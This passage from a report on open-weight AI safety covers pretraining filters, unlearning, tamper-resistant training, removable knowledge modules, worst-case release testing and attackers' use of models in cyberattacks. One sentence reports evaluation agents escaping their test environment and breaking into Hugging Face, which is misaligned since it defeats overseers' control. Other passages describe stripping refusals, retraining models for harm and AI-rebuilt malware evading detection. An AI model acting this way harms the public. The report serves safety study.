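The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the blocklist had caught, 8.4 per cent of the pretraining set. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on the filter, concede that this removed many harmless documents along with the dangerous ones. Filtering therefore loses harmless text as well as using computing time, although the filtered models did no worse on the team's tests of general knowledge and common sense.

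To measure what the models had failed to learn, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is closely related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Many of these questions can be answered without that knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four options scores 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The team therefore dropped every item that three other models could answer without reading the question. They also made a harder version in which the model judges each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance.

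The team then tried to tamper with the filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed, adjusting the weights about 10,000 times. The models still showed substantial resistance at the end, and O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over safeguards added after training. Training on unrelated encyclopaedia text did not bring the knowledge back either. Filtered models probably resist tampering better because an attacker has to teach them the missing knowledge, whereas refusal training leaves it in the weights and an attacker only has to unlock it.

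A less reassuring result came from an attack that disturbed the model's internal calculations without changing its weights. It recovered a surprising number of multiple-choice answers but failed on the harder version of the questions, so the team suspects that the attack gave the model a trick for choosing among options rather than restoring any knowledge of biology.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies at the time of use. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such passages by itself. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a model adds little here, since a person with the same search tool could read the passage directly. That argument is persuasive for single facts but less so for a long project, where someone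 has to know what to look for and how the pieces fit together. Casper and colleagues think that a model that lacks the relevant knowledge may search badly, as a human novice does, but they knew of no test of this on large models.

The method also seems to work better for some dangers than others. Knowledge of a particular virus comes from a small number of documents that a filter can find. Rudeness or a willingness to help with crimes can emerge from almost any text, and models that other teams trained without toxic material were not consistently harder to tamper with. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false information by mixing in biology papers that a language model had rewritten to contain errors, but this often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions.

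Filtering is mostly untested as a safeguard against hacking, the area where open-weight models have come closest to the frontier. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether developers can filter out offensive skills that overlap so closely with defensive ones. Much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming skill, which no developer would remove.

It is also unclear whether the result holds for larger models. The largest open-weight models have hundreds of times as many weights as the models in the experiment, and a larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* cites work at Anthropic in which filtering also reduced harmful capabilities and kept the useful ones. But an attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective, which suggests that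 success depends a good deal on how the developer does the filtering.

### Unlearning and training against simulated attacks

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. The developer trains the model further on two sets of text, one to forget and one to keep. Methods differ in how they use the text to forget.

Circuit breaking, which O'Brien and colleagues used as a point of comparison for their filter, works on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. For harmless text, training holds the activations where they were. For harmful text, it pushes them away from their old values. If *a* is the list of activations before training and *a′* the list after it, training drives

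cos(*a*, *a′*) = (*a* · *a′*) / (|*a*| |*a′*|)

towards zero, which means that the new numbers point in a direction unrelated to the old one. The later parts of the model then receive scrambled input and can't produce a useful answer.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested MaxEnt, a method that works on the model's output instead. On forbidden subjects, it trains the model to spread its probabilities as evenly as possible over every token that might come next, so the model can only guess.

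Unlearning can look as good as filtering when nobody tampers with the model, and circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice biology questions. Circuit breaking also made models worse at using dangerous passages that a user supplied, which filtering cannot do, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend combining the two. Unlearning is weaker when somebody changes the weights. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working after fine-tuning on the encyclopaedia text, which contained no harmful material, and Roland and colleagues reversed most of MaxEnt's effect with about half a million tokens. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or combined, held up when someone both tampered with the model and supplied a dangerous passage.

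Tamper-resistant training simulates attacks on a model before it is released. Typically, a program tampers with a copy of the model as an attacker would and measures how much harmful ability returns. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would restore less, and repeats the cycle. A variant called latent adversarial training needs less computation because it disturbs the model's activations during training instead of retraining a copy each time. Both methods include a second training goal that is meant to preserve the model's other abilities.

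Most of these methods have performed poorly when outsiders tried to break them. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attack the same defences, the best last for several hundred training steps. Part of that gap is a difference in units, because one step usually covers many examples. At ten examples a step, 300 steps cover 3,000 examples. But the outside tests also found attacks that the inventors had not tried, and defences that did hold tended to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues left one prominent method out of their comparison because it was expensive, delicate and had both of these problems in earlier tests. The UK AI Security Institute says that a few dozen examples can undo current methods within minutes.

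A defence trained against one kind of attack may do little against the next. Casper and colleagues suggest training against a wider mix of attacks or starting the defence in pretraining, but they acknowledge that methods applied to a finished model may never remove some knowledge deeply enough. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tries one remedy, scaling up the attacks simulated during training.

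The results are also hard to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences, and tuning every attack to each model. Tuning matters because a badly tuned attack can make a weak defence look strong.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge in removable modules

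AE Studio, a technology company, worked with Anthropic on a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which lets a model learn dangerous material while keeping it possible to remove what it learned. A gradient is the calculated direction in which each weight should move to improve the model's predictions. Ordinary training moves all the weights at once, so knowledge of any one subject spreads across the network. GRAM steers the changes from dangerous text towards a set of weights that the developer can later delete.

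Each layer of the model gets a large core block and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is a sum,

*h*ₒᵤₜ = E₁(*h*ᵢₙ) + *m*₂E₂(*h*ᵢₙ) + … + *m*ₙEₙ(*h*ᵢₙ),

in which E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The developer has to label the training text by subject. When a virology paper comes up, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the module always learns from the result. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the core as frozen at such moments, but this simplifies. In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues let the shared weights learn from about half of the batches of sensitive text. That improves the model's grasp of the subject when the module is on, at the cost of a less complete separation.

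They scored the results with a compute ratio. If a model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model does 60 per cent of the way through training, its ratio for virology is 0.6. A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing. Even a model that has never seen a virology paper can predict much of the English in one, so a ratio of 0.6 does not mean that 60 per cent of the dangerous knowledge remains.

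The first trial trained a tiny model of 26 million weights on children's stories sorted by topic. GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, compared with 0.96 for separately trained, filtered models. On stories about a deadline, one of the topics it was meant to lose, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering 0.65. A more realistic trial used a model of 800 million weights and 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. It also used about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again came close to filtering. Its modules could be switched on or off in any combination, so a single training run gave 16 versions of the model, while filtering took five runs to produce the five versions the team compared.

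GRAM did better than filtering when labels were missing. With half of the training text labelled, the ratio on subjects the model should have lost was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. A filter lets every unlabelled virology paper through, and the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, once a module has started to specialise, it seems to absorb most of what the model would learn from similar unlabelled papers. No developer can label a web-sized collection perfectly, so this tolerance for missing labels may be the method's most useful property for open releases.

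The main cost saving matters less to a developer who publishes one set of weights, because it needs only one filtered model and filtering already provides that. GRAM is more attractive if the company also wants to sell the full version to vetted laboratories. It could then delete the virology module, publish what remains and keep the complete model on its own servers. The withheld module would be small, though, and switching a module back on restores the capability. If it leaked, anyone with the matching public weights could presumably undo the protection.

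Roland and colleagues tested models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and found that the gap between what the models kept and what they lost grew with size. They ran the two largest sizes only once each, and one result at 5 billion did not fit the trend. They measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could do, and did not test whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nonetheless called modular training a possibly promising route to safer open weights in a position statement that Anthropic published in July. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a related idea to mixture-of-experts models, the design behind Kimi K3, by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can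 remove.

Like filtering, GRAM has difficulty with entangled knowledge. If an attack and everyday programming require the same skill, the developer has to decide which module to put it in, and either choice has a drawback.

### How much the resistance figures are worth

The published figures look very different until one sets the size of the attacks side by side.

| Defence | Adversarial training in the test | Outcome |
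|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt unlearning (Roland and colleagues) | about 0.5 million tokens | mostly reversed |
| Defences added after pretraining, as a group (Casper and colleagues) | several hundred steps | undone |
| Removable modules (Roland and colleagues) | about 0.5 million tokens | held about as well as filtering |
| Data filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | 305 million tokens, about 10,000 steps | substantial resistance |

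Roland and colleagues attacked GRAM with about one six-hundredth of the text used against the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Their finding that it resists tampering "about as well" as filtering therefore holds only against a weak attacker, and they expect a stronger one to recover part of the knowledge. The apparent gain in resistance with size also calls for caution, because they used the same half-million tokens on every model, and that is a much smaller amount relative to the training text of the larger models.

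The number of steps in an attack, even the ten thousand in the table, is a poor measure of how hard the attack is to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues themselves point out that anyone equipped to run 100 steps can easily run several thousand more. Casper and colleagues warn that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The runs in this test took much longer, about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 cards, but the cost was close to that estimate, at roughly $100 if each card rents for $3 an hour. Computation per token grows roughly in line with the number of weights in use, so the same attack on a model a hundred times larger would cost around $10,000. That would deter a hobbyist but not a well-funded criminal group.

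They are more hopeful that suitable text will be hard to find. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and they guess that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble good material. If so, filtering makes the attack depend on scientific knowledge, which, unlike computing power, an untrained would-be poisoner can't rent. But no one has measured how good the text has to be, and a single expert team could defeat the protection for everyone by publishing a retrained copy.

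It would help if other groups attacked the filtered models as hard as they have attacked unlearning. The 10,000-step figure comes from the people who built the filter, and the more favourable assessments of it are not independent, since O'Brien and Casper led both the experiment and the later review, and the UK AI Security Institute took part in both. Outside groups can run their own tests because the team published the models. There is also more reason to expect this defence to hold than there was for earlier ones, because filtering kept most of the knowledge out of the weights, while the earlier defences tried to hide knowledge that was still there.

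Filtering and removable modules both have to be in place when pretraining starts, so neither can be added to a released model. Developers also don't repeat pretraining for every release. Z.AI reused GLM-5.2's base model for GLM-5.3, so the newer model could inherit any dangerous knowledge from the base model's pretraining.

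## Testing a model and deciding whether to publish its weights

Developers can't withdraw an open-weight model after release, so they have to rely on the tests they ran before publishing it. Those tests need to cover what people could do with the model after changing it, and developers then have to judge how much that adds to existing dangers.

### What a test of the shipped model misses

Most safety tests send the model a request and score the reply. If the model declines, the testers record that it gave no help, whether it lacked the knowledge or only refused to share it. This is close to what users of a closed service will encounter, but people who download the weights can remove the refusals and use whatever knowledge the model has. CAISI measured how well GLM-5.2 resisted jailbreak prompts, but warned in the same assessment that users who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards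 however well it resists those prompts.

A worst-case evaluation therefore tests what a model can do after a determined user has modified it. Write *C*(*a*) for the model's ability at some harmful task after a modification *a*, and *C*(0) for its ability as shipped. Attackers can choose from a large set of modifications, *A*. Testers have time for only a smaller set, *S*, which includes leaving the model alone. Then

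*C*(0) ≤ max *C*(*a*) over *S* ≤ max *C*(*a*) over *A*.

An ordinary test measures how a model behaves without tampering, but releasing the weights exposes the public to the worst behaviour that tampering can produce. Tse and colleagues describe simulated tampering as giving an upper bound on this worst-case behaviour. That is optimistic, because it holds only if the testers are at least as skilled and well funded as any attacker and nobody later invents a better method. Otherwise, simulated tampering gives a lower bound, though a better one than an ordinary test gives.

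Z.ai's models show how much further training can raise a model's capability. On Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2 scores 24.4 per cent on ExploitBench, the test of building browser attacks. GLM-5.3, announced about two months later with the same base model and more post-training, scores 54.4 per cent. An accurate worst-case evaluation of GLM-5.2 in June would have had to anticipate most of that gain. Few criminals could repeat Z.ai's work, but a well-resourced team with its own data might.

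Testers have to consider modifications other than fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues list pruning (deleting some weights), quantization (storing the weights less precisely), merging two models and editing the activations while the model runs. They cite research in which larger models had a wider gap between their dangerous abilities with and without safeguards. One would expect this if refusals conceal knowledge that is still in the model, since a larger model contains more of it. They want developers to estimate the gap before deciding how large a model to train, and to retest whenever the training data, post-training, tools or form of release change materially. Under that rule, GLM-5.3 would need new tests even though its base model was old.

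### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI published an early example of a worst-case evaluation in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss. It had delayed the release the month before for more safety testing. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, the model practised tasks related to creating biological threats and could browse the web. Web access made the test more realistic, because an attacker's model can look up facts that it never learned. For cybersecurity, gpt-oss worked as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string.

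The researchers then compared the retrained model with closed and open-weight ones. It did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" for both subjects in its Preparedness Framework, its internal scale of dangerous capabilities. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might marginally increase what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

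The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it looks because OpenAI judged o3 as a model that it hosted and could monitor, and nobody can monitor a retrained gpt-oss in the same way. Without supervision, gpt-oss could be more dangerous than o3 even if it is somewhat weaker. The comparison with open models avoids this problem, since none of them is supervised, but its result depends on which models were available in the summer of 2025. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI measured the risk against a baseline that keeps changing, used its own framework and decided without external oversight.

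The study did correctly assume from the start that users would remove the model's refusals. People have since made hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues put downloads of its larger version at over three million a month. An assessment that relied on refusals would no longer hold. Because OpenAI didn't rely on them, its conclusion depends on how well its researchers imitated a capable attacker.

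It is unclear whether any frontier developer has published a comparable test since. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations. A year later, Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 listed many capability scores but none for a deliberately retrained copy. Kumari reports that after the release Anthropic, a competitor, abliterated GLM-5.3 and found that it refused less while still performing most of its normal tasks. That experiment tested whether the safeguards could be removed, but it did not try to raise the model's dangerous skills, which OpenAI had tried to do with gpt-oss.

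### Marginal risk

A worst-case evaluation measures what a modified model can do, but people may be able to do the same things without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add: identify the threat, describe the risk that exists without open models, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against the added risk, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. These steps can be applied, for example, to GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits.

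Testers need to define a specific threat, because "cybercrime" covers too many activities to measure. Suppose a criminal group has some technical skill but can't write browser exploits, and uses GLM-5.3 to turn a known browser flaw into a working attack. Without the model, the group could hire a specialist or buy an exploit from one. It could also try a closed model, but Anthropic gives Mythos only to vetted organisations, and ordinary services may block the request or ban the account. Older open models would have helped less. Kimi K3 could not build complete exploits, although CAISI noted that its safeguards allowed it to assist with exploit development.

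Existing defences include automatic browser updates and sandboxes, which limit what an attack can reach once it has taken over a web page. Both defences work equally well against exploits written by people or models, but they depend on fixes arriving before the attack.

The evidence of added risk comes mostly from Anthropic's tests, in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview. For this threat, GLM-5.3 added much to what people could already download. It added less to what a vetted Anthropic customer could do, but the criminals in the example are not vetted customers. The answer can therefore depend on the choice of baseline. The same procedure gives a milder result for GLM-5.2, which the UK AI Security Institute found comparable on narrow tasks to Opus 4.6, a four-month-old closed model. GLM-5.2 mainly added a lower price and the ability to use the model without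 being monitored.

Defenders can respond by installing fixes faster and by using the same model to find flaws first. The main uncertainties include how much this helps defenders and how much the model would actually help the group, since a success rate in a laboratory doesn't show how much faster or more often real criminals would succeed. The result also assumes that no other open model with the same skill would have appeared within weeks. If one had, withholding GLM-5.3 would have given defenders very little extra time.

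Tse and colleagues raise an objection to judging releases one at a time, which they take from the *International AI Safety Report*: small additions can compound into a large total even when each looks acceptable. Suppose every release raises the expected yearly harm from open models by 5 per cent, and every developer considers that negligible. After *n* releases the harm has grown by a factor of

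1.05ⁿ,

which passes 2 at the fifteenth release. Half a dozen developers publishing two or three models a year each would get there in about a year, and no single release would have failed the test.

Marginal analysis is right about what a single developer can achieve. Withholding the fifteenth model would prevent only the last 5 per cent increase in risk, because people already have the other fourteen. A defender can add that it seems unfair to hold one developer responsible for those, and that defences may have improved, so the existing risk that each new model multiplies could be falling. But marginal analysis leaves nobody responsible for the total risk, and it lets each developer use the others' releases as an excuse.

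One remedy would be to fix the baseline for a period, for example by comparing every release in a year with the models available on 1 January. Developers could then not justify a release by citing earlier ones from that year. But a fixed baseline would also block models when anyone can already download equally capable ones, and blocking such models would not reduce risk. Tse and colleagues recommend a looser version, in which developers periodically review whether the accumulated growth in capability has changed the right threshold for release. Marginal analysis needs some absolute limit of this kind, because without one a series of small increases in capability can pass any level.

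### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues try to set that limit in their November 2026 framework for Concordia AI and Z.AI. They say nobody had previously set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. They take their "red lines", or unacceptable outcomes, from a companion framework covering subjects such as hacking and biological threats. They then ask how much earlier an open-weight developer should stop.

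Their answer uses four dimensions. The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including any oversight. The threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger harm, from a malicious user to an accidental fault. Enabling capability is what the model can do without added safeguards, especially at the bottlenecks that decide whether a harmful project succeeds. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions create more exposure than society can absorb.

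Tse and colleagues conclude that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than a closed one. The argument follows from the first three dimensions. The developer of a closed model can judge it with the service's controls in place, while the developer of an open-weight model has to judge it without those controls and in the hands of people who will retrain it. A capability that is acceptable in a supervised service can therefore be too dangerous to release in a downloadable model.

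How much lower the threshold should be depends on what the testers measured. If they tested only the shipped model, the margin has to cover everything that tampering might add. A good worst-case evaluation already includes much of that, so applying the full margin would count it twice. A smaller margin would still make sense, because no one monitors the use of even an untampered open model. Tse and colleagues don't quantify the margin, but they allow that thresholds might rise over time if the user community becomes good at finding and fixing problems.

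Resilience is the hardest of the four to apply. Tse and colleagues write that the same capability could be acceptable in one society and unacceptable in another, depending on protections such as screening DNA orders and strengthening computer networks. But people in almost every country can download a published model at the same time. A developer that judges the risk by a well-defended country could expose one where hospitals run unpatched software and nobody screens DNA orders. Judging by the least protected country would rule out many more releases, and the framework has no rule for choosing between these two standards.

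The result of the assessment is one of three zones:

- Green means that the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, including from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned copies. The developer can publish the weights with documentation and ordinary safety practices.
- Yellow means that the risk is tolerable only with extra measures. The developer can release in stages, restrict access to vetted researchers or approved uses, or offer the model through an API while it evaluates a release of the weights.
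- Red means that the model has crossed a red line, and the developer suspends or postpones the release. If the model is already public, only outside measures remain, such as warnings and stronger defences.

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A closed developer can keep a yellow model behind identity checks for years, but an open-weight developer loses that option once it publishes the weights. A staged release reduces the risk only if something useful happens between stages, for example if testers find flaws that the developer fixes, defenders patch their software, or the developer decides against publishing.

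Tse and colleagues also scale the required scrutiny to a model's capability relative to the closed frontier. A model that exceeds the frontier needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One at parity needs standardised tests, and one well below it needs only simplified evaluation and self-governance. This spares small developers much work, but it again allows risk to accumulate. As closed models improve, a model "well below the frontier" in 2028 might be more dangerous than any model of 2026 and still qualify for simplified evaluation. The red lines should catch the worst cases if somebody tests whether models cross them.

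### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.ai had tried something like the yellow zone before it co-wrote the framework. When it announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it completed security assessments and strengthened its safeguards. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed a release of weights on safety grounds before. Wagner, who praised the release, also gave feedback on the later framework, so he isn't a complete outsider.

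Z.ai first gave access to a select group of launch partners, whom Baptista and Chen do not name. It planned to extend access gradually and to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. It also said that it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. People who download the weights get the effects of that training, but not the screening or monitoring. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modify or use a published model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

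Two weeks is short for this kind of testing. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. The two timelines are not strictly comparable, since CAISI had no publication deadline and Z.ai's staff knew their own model. But a worst-case evaluation takes longer than prompting, because testers have to retrain the model and then test it again.

The delay did not cover GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had already published Flash's weights, and lists the main model's as still to come. Kumari writes that Anthropic's researchers later gave Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw, and that it combined the two into an exploit. The work took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40. Holding back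 the largest model does less good if a smaller one with some of the same skills is already available.

Z.ai published much more about what GLM-5.3 can do than about how safe it is. The model card gives benchmark scores with detailed settings, so others can repeat the tests. Z.ai's disclosure ledger covers 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The maintainers of those projects can at least check their own entries. The model card reports no safety tests by Z.ai or its partners, so most of what outsiders know about the safeguards comes from tests they ran after Z.ai released the weights.

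| Z.ai's position at launch | What outsiders could establish |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 finds flaws slightly better than Mythos 5 (84.5 against 83.8 per cent on CyberGym) | Nobody had independently verified the scores when Baptista and Chen reported them |
| It is weaker at building attacks (54.4 against 78.0 per cent on ExploitBench) | Anthropic's tests put it close to the older Mythos Preview, as Kumari reports |
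| Z.ai trained it to reject malicious tasks | It refused none of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios, according to Pogorelec |
| Two weeks of assessment would precede the weights | Z.ai did delay the weights, but its model card gives no results from the assessment |

Irregular ran its 13 scenarios on the published weights of GLM-5.3. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment, and that NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading US systems. These results suggest that Z.ai was right to treat GLM-5.3 as a cyber risk and that the model's refusals gave little protection.

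Irregular also found a reason to doubt tests of how well models find vulnerabilities. It reviewed runs in which GLM-5.3 successfully found vulnerabilities that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80 per cent of those runs, code that the model had memorised contributed to the answer. Sometimes it gave an early clue, and sometimes it only supported what the model had already found. A model that remembers the original code can notice what has changed, which is easier than understanding an unfamiliar program. Cutting off internet access during the test does not prevent this, because the memorised code is stored in the model's weights. CyberGym also uses known vulnerabilities, so Z.ai's score of 84.5 per cent could overstate how well GLM-5.3 would do on private software.

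Under the framework, publishing the full weights without restriction is appropriate in the green zone, where even uncensored copies pose an acceptable risk. Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but give no evidence that it met this condition, though Z.ai may have tested for it privately. The exploit results from Anthropic's abliterated copy make it hard to assume that the model met the condition. Publishing the partners' findings, with the dangerous details removed, would have let others check. Even so, a two-week delay with a stated reason is better than releasing the weights with no delay.

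### How developers' policies compare

Much of the evidence on individual developers dates from 2025, and some of their policies may have changed since. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al., July 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to publish an advanced model's weights.

OpenAI has the most clearly documented practice of the five developers compared here. Before publishing gpt-oss, it tested a version trained to be malicious, and it requires organisations to register before they can use its models most capable of building exploits. In August 2026 its president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to the launch of GLM-5.3. OpenAI competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and weeks earlier OpenAI's own evaluation agents had escaped their test environment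 and broken into Hugging Face. Neither fact makes the warning wrong, but the break-in shows that keeping weights private is not enough to keep a model under control.

Meta had a written safety framework by 2025 but did not commit to publishing the results. It released its most advanced open-weight series that year without publishing an assessment against the framework, so outsiders could not tell whether Meta had followed it. Tse and colleagues cite version 2 of the framework as an example of a developer acknowledging that methods for monitoring a model after release remain underdeveloped.

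Mistral, the French developer, had published only a framework for moderating what users type into its models, with no further testing of dangerous capabilities. Such moderation protects Mistral's hosted service but does little to prevent misuse of downloaded weights. Mistral's practice may have improved, because it had reportedly committed to the European Union's voluntary code of practice, which encourages open-weight developers to focus on safeguards and documentation before release.

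DeepSeek published no test comparable to OpenAI's in the weeks after gpt-oss was released, but it submitted its R1 model to peer review. Tse and colleagues cite such review as good practice. The paper appeared in *Nature* in September 2025, about eight months after the weights were released. Reviewers who see a paper after the weights are public can correct claims about the model and improve how the developer tests its successor, but they can't affect the decision to publish them.

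Moonshot's criteria for publishing weights are harder to establish. Its licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro requires very large operators to reach a separate agreement. This regulates commercial hosting but does little to constrain an attacker with a private server. The US and UK institutes' test of Kimi K3 shows what the model's safeguards permitted, but not what Moonshot would have considered too dangerous to publish.

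These differences matter more for open-weight models than for closed ones. If one developer withholds a model after months of testing, another can publish a similar one with minimal evaluation, and anyone who wanted the first can use the second. Özcan and colleagues therefore want shared tiers with stricter conditions for more capable models. Developers could adopt these tiers voluntarily, but governments would have to make testing compulsory.

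### What hosting platforms can still do

A site such as Hugging Face can require people to identify themselves or agree to conditions before they download a model. This preserves some of the control that a developer gives up by publishing weights, and it suits a yellow-zone model that researchers need to examine. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might eventually limit some weights to verified users and approved purposes. But one approved user can upload the file somewhere else. A developer could perhaps put a different watermark in the weights of each user's copy, so that it could trace a leak to its source. Tse and colleagues say that existing watermarks of this kind can survive some modification but that people can defeat them with effort.

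Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers have more control than sites that only store the files, because requests pass through their servers. They can check identities, watch for abuse and warn one another about attacks they have seen. A customer banned by one company can move to a less careful one, so these checks work best if most of the large companies adopt them.

Platforms also struggle to keep track of altered copies. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 lists three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantised ones, but such lists depend largely on uploaders naming the model they started from, and somebody who has removed a model's safeguards may prefer not to. Researchers are developing ways to infer a model's ancestry from its weights, which could help platforms find unlabelled copies. Tse and colleagues note that the conditions attached to an original model often disappear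 when people upload a modified one. Platforms could make the rules clearer to honest users by carrying those conditions over automatically, but they would still have to find the copies whose uploaders hid their origin.

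## Cyberattack and cyber defence with open models

Much of a cyberattack is routine work, such as searching for victims, reading unfamiliar code, writing and repairing tools, and sorting through stolen data. Most of the detailed evidence of how attackers use AI for this work comes from closed models, because their providers can read the logs. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the stronger Fable or Mythos models. By June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Attackers could therefore probably have done some of the same work with downloaded weights, though less of the work that takes many steps.

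### What a model saves an attacker

Criminals automated the search for targets long before language models existed, so a model saves them little time on scanning and more on understanding what they find. One Russian-speaking criminal repeated a successful attack against about thirty AI companies in four days, adapting it slightly to each. The time a stranger needed to learn how an unusual system worked used to give its owner some protection. Anthropic considers that protection gone, but equipment with no public documentation probably still has some.

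Finding new flaws in software has usually required scarce experts. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to examine the software of network devices around the clock. In one month, one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. The students were not beginners, since one had interned at a security company. People with less background seem to gain less. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) studied prompt logs from hackers' machines for Cisco Talos, the research arm of the network company Cisco. He repeatedly saw unskilled users send AI-written reports, probably of little value, to programmes that pay for newly found flaws.

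Open-weight models can also help find and exploit software flaws. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports on a test in which Anthropic's researchers worked with GLM-5.3. The model found several previously unknown flaws in the part of a popular browser that runs web-page code and combined them into an attack that could read any file on the machine.

An attacker who knows about a flaw still needs a working exploit, and if the flaw is already public, a model can do most of the programming. A French-speaking hacker, whom Biasini rates as a novice-to-intermediate developer, used AI to turn published research on a flaw called React2Shell into a system for collecting passwords and keys. The target list had 9,180 hosts, and the recovered files held data from 54 of them.

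A success rate of 0.6 per cent can still pay if attempts are cheap. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the attacker profits when the average gain *G* from a success satisfies

*G* > *c* / *p*.

At this hacker's success rate, a successful attack must bring in more than 170 times the cost of an attempt to be profitable. If an attempt costs $85, the list price of a full Opus run on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network, that is about $14,500. If it costs $1.19, the price of the same run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about $200 is enough. The cheaper model would fail more often, so the real gap between these thresholds is smaller, but low prices make it worthwhile to attack small businesses that a skilled criminal would once have ignored.

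Once inside a network, an attacker has to work out which accounts and machines lead to something valuable, which used to take a skilled person. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. According to Anthropic, such operators often did not understand the networks they were in and left the details to Claude.

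A model can also help attackers recover from detection with less work. In a Russian espionage operation, AI agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and kept rebuilding it until it went undetected. Defenders used to gain time whenever they wrote a new detection rule, because attackers had to rework their tools by hand.

Extortionists need to know what their stolen data is worth. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. A model can search and sort that much data far faster than a person. The security company Sysdig reported in July 2026 that it had seen the first completely autonomous attack with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, adds that a later version went after companies' trained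 AI models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup. A model probably saves less work at the end, since the victim still has to decide to pay and the criminals still have to collect the money without getting caught.

### Documented use of open-weight models

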